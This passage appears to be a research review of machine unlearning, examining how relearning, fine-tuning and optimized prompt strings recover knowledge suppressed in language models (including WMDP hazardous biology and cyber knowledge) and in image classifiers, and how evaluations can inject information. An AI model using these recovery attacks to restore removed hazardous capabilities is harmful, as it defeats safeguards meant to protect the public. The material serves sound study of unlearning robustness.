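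The original model answered about 85% correctly. Suppression reduced this to about 75% when it covered a tenth of the questions, and to below 50% when it covered two fifths or more. Relearning raised the score at every level of suppression, but the average over five random seeds never returned to the original's score. The gap widened with more suppression, although the relearning data grew by the same amount. We would expect the opposite if stronger suppression created features that relearning could use. But suppression lasted 20 passes through the data and may have damaged the model in ways that relearning did not repair.

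*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) also reports that scores recovered without exceeding the original. The original Llama2-7B scored 5.21 on a test based on WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge. After unlearning and relearning, it scored 4.88 with GA, 5.01 with NPO, and 3.82 with MOX, the study's own method. The relearning setup follows Hu and colleagues, who avoided training on the answers, so the model had less opportunity to add new knowledge to whatever it had kept. The study doesn't show how much these scores would vary across repeated runs.

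### When relearning teaches the test

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without restoring any of its earlier knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) call one form of this problem information injection, in which the evaluation itself adds information to the model. To demonstrate it, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a widely used benchmark about invented authors, and fine-tuned the language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so its pretraining data could not have included these authors. Fine-tuning still clearly improved its accuracy on questions about authors not covered in the fine-tuning questions.

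The improvement can't come from recovered knowledge, because the model had none to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute it to patterns that the questions share. A model might learn what the correct options tend to look like. If someone had suppressed a model's knowledge of TOFU and run the same test, the rise in accuracy would have looked like evidence that the knowledge had survived.

Learning how to answer can have a similar effect. Suppose a test gives credit only for answers in a required form. The original model knows half the answers, guesses the rest from four options, and uses the right form 90% of the time:

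score = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 56%

After suppression and relearning, it knows only 45% of the answers but always uses the right form:

score = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 59%

After relearning, the model scores about 3 points above the original even though it has less knowledge. Song and colleagues tried to avoid such effects by computing the relearning loss only on the answers. This stops the model from learning the wording of the questions, but it can still learn how to write an answer.

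Answer format may also explain some odd mathematics results in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. The original Qwen-2.5-7B solved 80.1% of GSM8K problems but only 9.0% on MATH, a harder test. NPO training to suppress mathematics raised its MATH score to 24.1% at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, and relearning then lowered it to 16.5%. The relearned model still scored 7.5 points above the original, but the whole gain came from suppression. Perhaps the original lost marks for how it wrote its answers, and suppression happened to change that. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, the relearned NPO model scored 2.5 points above the original on GSM8K but 4.3 points below it on MATH.

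Feng and colleagues show how much the scoring rule can affect measured recovery. A multiple-choice test can compare either the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A to D or the average probability it gives to the words in each answer. On WMDP-Bio, fine-tuning unlearned models tended to restore the original model's accuracy under letter scoring but not under word scoring, especially after NPO. The models may have relearned how to choose a letter while their knowledge of the answer remained suppressed. Models also tended to recover with fewer examples when relearning used the same format as unlearning, whether multiple-choice questions or scientific text.

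Even a test that changes only the prompt can add information. Earlier researchers found a 100-token string that made an unlearned model answer nearly 55% of about 1,300 WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that the string could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode that many correct answers. This is only an upper limit, and the search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no access to most of the answers. In their own experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the whole test, then used that copy to search for a string. Adding the string to the prompts of the model that had not been trained on the test raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information about the answers, or it may have helped the model use what it already knew. Fine-tuning can add far more information because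 it can change millions or billions of weights.

Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test may inject and checking for the suppressed knowledge in several answer formats. It also helps to test on questions held out from relearning, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measures recovery by accuracy on such questions. But this is not enough by itself, because Phi-1.5 improved on held-out questions without any earlier knowledge of the authors. *BLUR* (2025) also uses relearning text written to exclude the answers. All of its relearning sets still reversed some of the unlearning, and those that overlapped more with the forget set reversed more. Text without answers can still teach a format, and Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentence structure drives recovery more than a similar topic does.

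Attacking a model that never learned a capability shows how much of the relearning score can come from the attack itself. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies relearning attacks to classifiers trained without one of ten classes. Before the attack, they recognized none of the examples from the missing class. The paper's own attack raised this to 33% on average, ranging from 12% to 54% depending on the class. An older attack raised it to 11% on average. An unlearned classifier that reached 33% under the stronger attack might therefore have retained nothing about the class.

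The same check can also rule out injection. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone, and the classifiers' accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never trained on the forget set stayed at 50% in the same test, so the retain set had not taught the missing answers.

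## Knowledge that returns without being retaught

To keep a relearning test from teaching the answers, researchers can split the suppressed facts into two groups, retrain the model on one group and ask about the other. If knowing the facts in one group doesn't help the model guess those in the other, the retraining data cannot supply the missing answers, so any that return must come from the model's weights.

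### Retraining on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as fully removed when the model's final weights and the fact have zero mutual information. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that date. If unlearning fully removes the date, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate mutual information directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from the number of held-out answers that return after retraining.

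The researchers put most of their work into making the facts independent. One dataset has questions about the years of 20th-century events. For another, they sorted the 58 subject sets of MMLU into ten broad categories, retrained on four and tested on a fifth. WMDP needed more filtering because it contains near-duplicates (two questions are about the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee) and groups of questions that test one skill. Removing these cut its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. The last dataset pairs randomly generated names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

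They unlearned each dataset from Llama 3 8B using plain statements of the facts, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Each run retrained on 628 facts and tested 157 others. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (the GA+GD of the Yi-6B experiments) and training on incorrect answers. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

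For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of the common methods of 2024, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when the researchers applied RMU to the event dates so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

The denominator is the original model's score after the same extra training, a comparison that *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* lacks. But the ratio includes lucky guesses as well as recovered knowledge. If the original scores 60% on four-choice questions, a model that knows nothing will score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, which is still most (79%) of the original's lead over guessing.

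### Birthdays that stayed lost

The random birthdays are the only one of the four datasets that allows a never-trained control. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays, when trained on some of them, reached at most 31.2% on the rest. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the best score across several learning rates and passes through the data. Information injected by retraining therefore explains very little of the recovery on this dataset. For the other datasets, the assumption that the retraining facts don't reveal the held-out ones depends on the researchers' judgment and their checks for duplicates.

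This cleanest dataset also produced the exception, a recovery rate below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers, though the rate remained high after RMU. If the original model scored close to 100%, a rate below 35% means about the same accuracy as the never-trained control. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays in a superficial way that unlearning could easily reverse. They warn that tests on freshly taught facts can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is on pretrained knowledge.

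In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. With those duplicates, retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to replace the duplicates, retraining mostly failed to recover it. The researchers don't explain why such a small flaw in the data made so much difference.

The researchers also checked that the test can detect hidden birthdays when they are known to be there. They taught the birthdays by training only the first half of the network's layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and then unlearned them by training only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, while accuracy on other random birthdays was 82%. Retraining on part of the forget set brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. Since the test works on facts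 of this kind, the low recovery in the main experiment is some evidence that gradient difference destroyed the birthdays there.

### Images that come back with the retain set

Retraining can restore forgotten examples even when it includes none of the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues found this in image classifiers that they retrained on the retain set alone. Their forget set was 500 unusual airplane images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They avoided typical images because a classifier can usually recognize a typical airplane it has never seen, which makes accuracy on such images a poor measure of forgetting. A classifier trained without the 500 unusual images recognized slightly under half of them. After unlearning, only ten passes through the retain set raised accuracy on these images from about 50% to nearly 100%. This happened with several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking,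 random relabeling and SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's.

The effect was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. The accuracy of the classifier treated with SCRUB rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while that of the never-trained classifier fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had left the classifier with much more knowledge of this forget set to begin with. All the results come from single runs.

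The researchers looked for properties of the weights that predict recovery. One is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights:

distance = √(sum of the squared changes in all weights)

Suppressed knowledge recovered most after the methods that had moved the weights least. The other property is linear mode connectivity, which is tested by blending two models' weights in different proportions and measuring the accuracy of each blend. If accuracy stays high for every blend, no barrier separates the models. There was no barrier between the original classifier and the SCRUB one, but there was a clear one between the original and the classifier retrained from scratch. Distance was the better predictor of resistance to relearning, since one method that created a barrier without moving the weights far resisted less well.

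Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods that increase distance to test whether it matters. The simplest adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. The table compares this method with training on the retain set under weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Each cell gives accuracy on the forgotten airplanes before and after relearning on the retain set.

| Passes of unlearning | Weight decay | Noise |
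|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% → 100% | 44% → 61% |
| 10 | 95% → 99% | 53% → 61% |
| 50 | 60% → 82% | 51% → 60% |
| 100 | 42% → 66% | 46% → 59% |

Noise made the classifiers much more resistant after a single pass, but it also reduced their accuracy on ordinary test images. Relearning repaired some of that damage, so part of the remaining rise may be general improvement. Distance between weights does not prove erasure on its own either, because a network's weights can change a great deal without changing what it computes, as with the rescaled weight in the one-feature model.

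The weight-decay method never trains on the forget set, so sharper features are as unlikely here as in the grammar and bilingual models. After 50 passes, relearning still raised accuracy by 22 points.

### One name brings back another

Hu and colleagues used a small artificial example to show how training on one piece of text can restore another. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b to memorize sequences of common first names, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark" several times. They then made the model unlearn sequences of male names until it never produced the pair. For relearning, they retrained it on the sequences, each cut off at "Anthony", so this training text never included "Mark". They then gave it 100 new sequences ending in "Anthony" and checked whether it continued with "Mark".

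| Times the pair was repeated | 7 relearning steps | 12 steps | 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

The loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony", although only "Anthony" was in the training data. A copy of Llama-2-7b that had never learned the sequences did not produce the pair when fine-tuned on the same text.

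An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the original model's logit is 4 for "Anthony" and 3 for "Mark" after "Anthony", and unlearning subtracts a shared penalty of 7 from both. The logits fall to −3 and −4, or probabilities of 5% and 2%. The easiest way to relearn "Anthony" is to reduce the penalty, say from 7 to 2. This raises the probability of "Anthony" to 88% and that of "Mark" to 73%, without any training on "Mark". If the pair was rare and "Mark" started with a logit of 0, the same change raises its probability only to 12%, because the original association was weak.

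The same mechanism would explain how Hu and colleagues recovered forgotten book titles from the TOFU benchmark. They retrained an unlearned model on text that named one book by each invented author, then asked the model for the others. It produced correct titles in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on the number of steps, while a model that had never learned about the authors produced none after the same training.

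Hu and colleagues also varied the relearning text in the names experiment. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, female names restored it 20% of the time, and gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" both restored it 9% of the time. They conclude that relearning works better when the text is more closely related to the forget set. But the female names contain neither "Anthony" nor "Mark", and they worked better than the Japanese text, which does contain "Anthony". The female names resemble the forget set in form, since both are lists of English first names.

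### Sentence structure instead of topic

Yoon and colleagues used TOFU to separate the form of a question from its topic. Their model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. They tested whether it could give each forgotten author's full name from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other contained questions in the same form as the test, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

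They measured similarity in form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer text

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one change, so their similarity is 0.75. The average similarity to the test set was 0.45 for questions about other authors and 0.23 for questions about the same authors. The table shows how often the relearned model gave the correct full name.

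| Relearning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The first relearning set brought back none of the forgotten names, even though its questions often included them. The second set contained none of those names. A model trained without the ten authors scored 0% with either set, so neither set had taught it the answers. Judging by the percentages, the test probably covered only about ten names, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

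Much of the apparent forgetting was an inability to start the answer. Most answers began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is…", and gradient ascent raised the loss on that phrase more than on the name. When Yoon and colleagues put the phrase into the prompt, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any relearning. Retraining on other authors' names restored the phrase, which seems to be why the forgotten names returned.

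Varying the wording of the questions before unlearning removed much of this weakness. Supplying the phrase then produced the name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning, and never after more steps. Relearning brought back no names after more than 50 steps of unlearning. The model also kept more of what it knew about the other authors.

Given these results, the multiple-choice format shared by Deeb and Roger's retraining and test questions may explain why facts from one MMLU category could restore facts from an unrelated one. This doesn't weaken their evidence that the knowledge survived, but it means recovery can depend heavily on the attacker's choice of format. A tester who retrains on related text in the wrong format could recover nothing and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

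Structure may not be the whole explanation. The two TOFU sets differ in task as well as wording, because only one trains the model to supply a name. In a WMDP experiment by Hu and colleagues, general biology text in English raised an unlearned model's accuracy from 25% to 48%, and similar text in German raised it to 44%, while gibberish had almost no effect. The German text would have had little surface similarity to the English forget set, so its biology content presumably mattered.

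Yoon and colleagues also tested questions about Harry Potter. A passage about the series restored little of the knowledge, even though it answered five of the ten test questions. Similarly worded questions about other fictional worlds restored much more, and some scores exceeded the original model's. But the original model had not been trained as a chatbot or given the same practice in answering questions, and that practice alone could have raised its score.

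### Why the order of unlearning matters

Qian and colleagues designed a staged procedure, layered unlearning, to replace the single shared inhibitor with several separate ones. Because the first stage preserves group B, it has to create an inhibitor that affects only group A. The second stage can use one that both groups share. In their simple classifier, the protection works in only one direction.

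| Unlearning | Accuracy on A after relearning B | Accuracy on B after relearning A |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups together | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A first, then both | 0.30 | 0.96 |

Relearning B removes the shared inhibitor but leaves the one specific to A. Relearning A removes both inhibitors, so B returns as well. The order therefore determines which data gets the extra protection. Before relearning, accuracy on both groups was 0.01 or 0.02 under either procedure, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have distinguished the two procedures.

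The pattern also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Qian and colleagues divided WMDP at random into groups A, B and C and unlearned them in that order with RMU. Retraining on questions from C brought accuracy on A to only 26%, compared with 43% after ordinary RMU. But retraining on A brought accuracy on C to 50%, slightly more than the 45% after ordinary RMU.

A model without the knowledge would score 26% by guessing. But when the researchers retrained the model on scientific text for C instead of questions, accuracy on A rose to 36%. Unless that text contained answers for A, the model still had some of the knowledge that the 26% score suggested was gone. Deeb and Roger anticipated this weakness, noting that retraining on some facts may not reveal others if each one is hidden in a different place. So while high recovery is good evidence that knowledge survived, low recovery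 is much weaker evidence that it was removed.

### When suppression marks the answer

Held-out facts can show that a model's weights hold the answers, but they can't show whether suppression made those answers easier to relearn. Calculating savings requires knowing how long a model never trained on the facts takes to learn them, and such a model will never learn a random birthday from data that leaves it out.

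A recovery test also doesn't show how the answer got into the model's weights. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer, and training on incorrect answers raises the probability of every option except the correct one. Either method could in principle mark the right answer in the weights of a model that had never known it. Retraining on other questions might then teach the model to choose the option it had learned to avoid. Suppression would then have made the fact easier to recover, but the test would wrongly count the recovered answer as surviving knowledge.

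Researchers could use the random birthdays to test whether suppression itself supplies the information. They would take a model that has never learned the birthdays, apply gradient difference to all of them, retrain it on four fifths and test it on the rest. A score clearly above the control's 31.2% would mean that suppression had supplied the information. Deeb and Roger do not report this test, but their other results make a large effect unlikely. Gradient difference and training on incorrect answers are the two methods that could leave information about the correct answers in the model, yet the birthdays mostly did not return after either one. They did return after RMU, whose random vector is unrelated to the correct answer.

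## What measurements inside the models show

Suppression could leave the features behind a model's answers unchanged, damage them or sharpen them, and only sharpening would support the contrastive-feature explanation. Retraining shows what a suppressed model can recover, but not which of these happened. Comparing the model's activations before and after suppression can help answer that. In the grammar networks, the activations stayed almost the same long after the behavior had disappeared, but those networks never trained on a forget set. Most of the evidence from methods that do train on one comes from image classifiers and small language models.

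### Undoing unlearning with one matrix

An image classifier has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, a final linear layer that turns those numbers into a score for each class. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, made classifiers unlearn three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then looked for a single matrix *W* that turns the unlearned encoder's output back into the original encoder's output:

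*W* minimizes the sum of ‖original features − *W* × unlearned features‖² over a set of validation images

Solving this takes about six seconds and requires no further training of the network. In one test, the researchers fed the converted features into the original head. In a second test, which doesn't need the original model, they fitted a new head directly to the image labels. The table gives accuracy on test images from the forgotten classes.

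| Model | CIFAR-10, matrix | CIFAR-10, new head | SVHN, matrix | SVHN, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% (no matrix) | 95.1% | 95.0% (no matrix) | 95.5% |
| Eleven existing unlearning methods | 82–95% | 82–95% | 91–94% | 91–95% |
| Never trained on the classes | 70% | 72% | 88% | 89% |
| One-point contraction | 44% | 32% | 51% | 46% |

Before these repairs, the eleven unlearned CIFAR-10 models had scored between 0% and 7.5%. (On SVHN, gradient ascent had barely worked, leaving accuracy at 63%.) But the never-trained classifier also reaches 70% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on SVHN, because general visual features and some labeled examples are enough to recognize most images of a new class. With the matrix, earlier learning therefore adds 11 to 24 points on CIFAR-10 and only 2 to 6 on SVHN. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found a similar baseline, in which a simple classifier trained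 on a retrained network's features recognized 45% of images in a class the network had never learned.

Two of the eleven methods change only the last three layers, so the features from earlier layers can't have changed. Jung and colleagues also showed that a developer can pass the usual tests without changing the encoder. They calculated a new head that gives forget-set images a score of zero, which cut accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes to 0.4% and slightly raised accuracy on the others. Other experiments recover less. *FG-OrIU* (2026) used a frozen encoder and a new head to recover 15% to 70% of the original performance after existing methods had been applied.

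None of the eleven methods made the forgotten classes easier to recognize than they had been in the original model. With a new head, the original scored 95.1% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes and the best unlearned model scored 94.6%. The features mostly survived, with some damage. But accuracy measures only how well the classes can be separated, so a feature could have become stronger without raising accuracy.

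One-point contraction, Jung and colleagues' own method, pushes the outputs for all forget-set images toward zero. A new head then labels 33.3% of the training images from the three forgotten classes correctly, the score it would get by giving them all the same label. It still classifies the other seven classes well. This suggests that suppression can destroy the distinctions among the forgotten classes, which made up the skill, while clearly separating the forget set from everything else.

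### Neurons that hold the answer down

In language models, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for neurons that push against a suppressed answer. They made Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, unlearn facts about celebrities and calculated each neuron's influence on the right answer:

attribution = activation × change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

A neuron with a positive attribution makes the answer more likely, and one with a negative attribution makes it less likely. If unlearning erased the knowledge, positive attributions should shrink. But with most methods, negative attributions grew more than positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues conclude that unlearning creates "spurious unlearning neurons", which hide knowledge that is still there. With gradient difference, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention heads that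 determine which earlier words the model uses.

To test this idea, they ran unlearning with gradient difference plus a penalty for changing negative attributions. They then retrained the models on either part of the forget set or 1,000 unrelated instructions, and tested them on forgotten questions left out of the retraining.

| Unlearning method | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% | After unrelated instructions |
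|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Gradient difference with the penalty | 15% | 14% | 13% |

The penalty greatly reduced recovery, as expected if the new neurons were hiding the answers. But the low scores are hard to interpret, partly because the forget set contains only about 33 questions. The test includes only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so every model starts at 0%. Each question has three options, so a model with no knowledge would get about a third of the questions right if retraining merely reshuffled its guesses. Gradient ascent's 68% shows real recovery, but none of the scores in the last column do.

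Yang and colleagues found that positive attributions also rose after gradient difference. This is the closest these studies come to direct evidence of sharpening, but Yang and colleagues' definition of attribution can produce such a rise by itself. This can happen, for example, when one neuron adds to the answer's logit and suppression creates a second neuron that subtracts from it.

| Second neuron's effect on the logit | Total logit | Attribution of the first neuron | Attribution of the second |
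|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.21 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| −5 | −3 | 0.09 | −0.23 |

The first neuron adds 2 to the logit in every row. Its attribution nearly doubles under moderate suppression and falls by more than half under deep suppression, because the probability is most sensitive to the logit when the probability is near 50%. Calculating attributions from the logit instead of the probability would avoid this problem.

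### Switching off French

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can then change one feature while the model runs. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing a single feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched its output language with up to 90% success.

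*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* used this approach on Gemma 3. Switching off one French feature suppressed the model's ability to write French, but the model still understood French and did as well as before on MMLU. Writing a language and understanding it can therefore depend on different parts of a network. This may also be why Luo and colleagues' bilingual model stopped writing French before it lost the ability to predict French text.

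In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), switching off French features raised the loss on French text much more than on text in other languages. The higher loss doesn't imply worse comprehension, because loss measures how well a model predicts the next French word, which is close to measuring what it would write.

Suppressing a feature this way does not change the model's weights, and turning the feature back on restores French without relearning. This shows how suppression could leave knowledge intact, but not that unlearning by fine-tuning does the same.

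### When protecting other skills weakens a feature

Researchers can follow a known feature through training in a smaller network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct the features from them. Two of the features, A and B, lay in opposite directions along the same line. The researchers trained the networks to stop outputting B, then measured how well B could still be detected. They used AUROC, the chance that an input containing B gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

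When the encoder could not change, suppression reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.50. Restoring one number, the constant added to B's output, raised the score to 0.82. When the encoder could change at the same rate as the rest of the network, the same repair left the score at 0.50. B's contribution to the four numbers also fell, from 0.2 to 0.002.

Samanta and colleagues then took networks that had learned to suppress B while the encoder was fixed, let the encoder change, and trained different outputs separately. They tested each network with probes, which are separate classifiers trained to detect B from the network's activations. A linear probe draws a straight boundary, while a tree probe can find more complicated patterns.

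| Further training | Size of B's contribution | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Other 15 outputs, B sometimes present | 0.0025 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always absent | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| B's output only | 0.176 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B, even though that training had no target for B. B was statistically independent of the other features, so it could only interfere with their reconstruction. In the researchers' simplified calculation, the extra error grows with the square of B's contribution, so training shrinks that contribution.

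Protecting other skills can thus have the opposite effect from the one the contrastive-feature explanation requires. This happened here only because B was present in the inputs for the other tasks. A retain set without any trace of the target would not have this effect, as in the third row. Training only B's output raised both probe scores by less than 0.02, which is small compared with the variation between networks, and reduced B's contribution by 12%.

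### Toxic text makes toxicity a clearer feature

Pretraining research provides better evidence that exposure to unwanted material can make a feature more distinct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on more toxic text would be easier to make polite.

They started with a transformer whose activations had only four dimensions and trained it on sequences with 12 features. Since there were more features than dimensions, the features had to share directions. Li and colleagues measured how much each one overlapped with the others:

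entanglement = largest absolute cosine between a feature's direction and any other feature's direction

An entanglement score of 0 means that a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with another feature. With 12 features in four dimensions, the most entangled feature can't score below √(8/44), or about 0.43. Features with plenty of training data scored about 0.8. Features with less data scored higher, but their scores fell as the researchers added data.

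They then trained language models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, a collection of filtered web text, and added posts from the forum 4chan. They varied the toxic share from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of clean text the same. Probes on the attention heads recognized toxic text slightly better in the 25% model than in the clean one, by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points on average. The 25% model also had more heads whose probes did especially well.

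To make the models less toxic, the researchers shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxicity direction as the models generated text. They scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100 and checked for damage by measuring the loss on ordinary web text.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% toxic model | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% toxic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
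| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering made the 10% model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage. The benefit was greatest at 10% and partly reversed at higher percentages. Preference training (DPO), which changes the weights, also worked better on the 10% model, reducing its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. However, strong steering damaged the 10% model more than the clean one. A less entangled feature should have led to less damage, unless the same steering setting moved the 10% model's activations further.

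These results show that learning more about a subject can make it easier to control, but not that suppression has the same effect, since the models learned to predict toxic text in the ordinary way. The researchers also steered only toward less toxic text. In the one-feature model, a stronger feature speeds up training in both directions, so the 10% model should return to toxic writing faster after DPO than the clean model would. Relearning tests on both models could check this prediction.

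### Forget-set words as triggers

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning itself trains a model to respond to the target. The paper compares unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants examples in the training data so that a particular word makes the model misbehave. In RMU, the forget set acts as the planted data, its words are the triggers, and the random vector is the planted response.

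As a result, a single word from the forget set can make the model answer a harmless question incorrectly. O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar after circuit breaking, when models failed biology questions even though the prompt contained the answer. Dang and colleagues reduce the problem by adding small amounts of random noise to the activations for retain-set text during unlearning, so the model becomes less sensitive to such disturbances.

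The contrastive-feature explanation requires unlearning to improve the model's ability to detect the trigger. But unlearning may simply attach a new response to a detector that already exists, which in the one-feature model would change the weight *w* but not the feature strength *a*. Even models trained on filtered data can tell medical words from other words, so a model that knows medicine hardly needs unlearning to make that distinction. The mathematical part of the argument doesn't show a stronger detector either. It treats the disturbance from a forget-set word as small random noise centered on zero, whereas a fixed response to a trigger would push the activations in a consistent direction.

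Yang and colleagues found a clearer trace of what unlearning had targeted. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. After gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 ranked the right answer above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while always picking the answer these layers ranked lower would be right about 80% of the time. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), a paper on image models, had described a similar "Streisand effect", where poorly designed forgetting draws attention to the data it was meant to hide. Yang and colleagues' model had learned the answers before unlearning, so the trace could depend on that knowledge. The test proposed for the random birthdays would avoid this problem.

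### When warnings teach what they warn against

A model can also learn a skill directly from material presented as a bad example. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code, with or without warnings such as "DO NOT USE". He then asked the model for new code and counted how often it had the same kinds of flaw.

| Fine-tuning data | Flawed outputs |
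|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without warnings | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |

The model trained with warnings included the warning in every output, so it had learned to reproduce the whole pattern. In a different model, a sparse-autoencoder feature linked to running code was about equally active for insecure code with and without a warning, but much less active for safe code.

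The study is small. All its percentages for flawed outputs in this comparison are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. The two kinds of insecure training data would then have led to 25 and 23 flawed outputs, and these results would also be compatible with warnings reducing flaws by 25 percentage points. Enkhbayar tested only code and used no model larger than 3 billion parameters.

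This training also differs from suppression in that it raised the probability of insecure code that followed a warning, whereas gradient ascent lowers the probability of forget-set text. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether gradient ascent sharpens features. It is more relevant to the design of controls, because a supposedly never-trained model could learn a skill from examples of what not to do.

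### A readable feature may not be usable

A probe can find information that has little effect on what the model does. Enkhbayar identified four features that were more active when the model wrote insecure code, but 88% of outputs were still flawed when those features were set to zero during generation. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier found that suppressing biology knowledge required pushing biology features to negative values, because setting them to zero was ineffective. By contrast, the single French feature had a large effect on writing, though not on comprehension.

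Relearning also requires training to strengthen the feature's effect quickly. A probe can amplify a faint signal, but a model with a faint feature starts relearning with small gradients. In the one-feature model, relearning time is proportional to 1/*a*². If we use the size of B's contribution in Samanta and colleagues' networks as a rough measure of *a*, the drop from 0.200 to 0.176 would make relearning about 30% slower, even though both probe scores rose slightly. A drop to 0.0025 would make it 6,400 times slower, although the tree probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.72. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced that score to 0.51, so the remaining signal was also fragile. An optimizer such as Adam could offset some of this slowdown.

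### Linking features to relearning speed

To test the contrastive-feature explanation directly, researchers would need to measure the relevant features before and after suppression, then check whether the change predicts how fast the model relearns. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) comes close to the second step. It compares unlearning methods at about the same WMDP accuracy and finds that the models recover at different speeds when retrained. But the methods differ in many ways, so sharper features are only one possible reason for the different speeds.

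A fuller experiment could suppress the same skill to different degrees in many copies of one model, then measure how strongly each copy's features respond to new text on the topic. Measuring only the gap between forget-set and retain-set activations is not enough, because the gap also widens when the response to retain-set text weakens. The experiment should also check whether the features still distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the topic, since after one-point contraction they still identified the group but no longer distinguished the classes within it.

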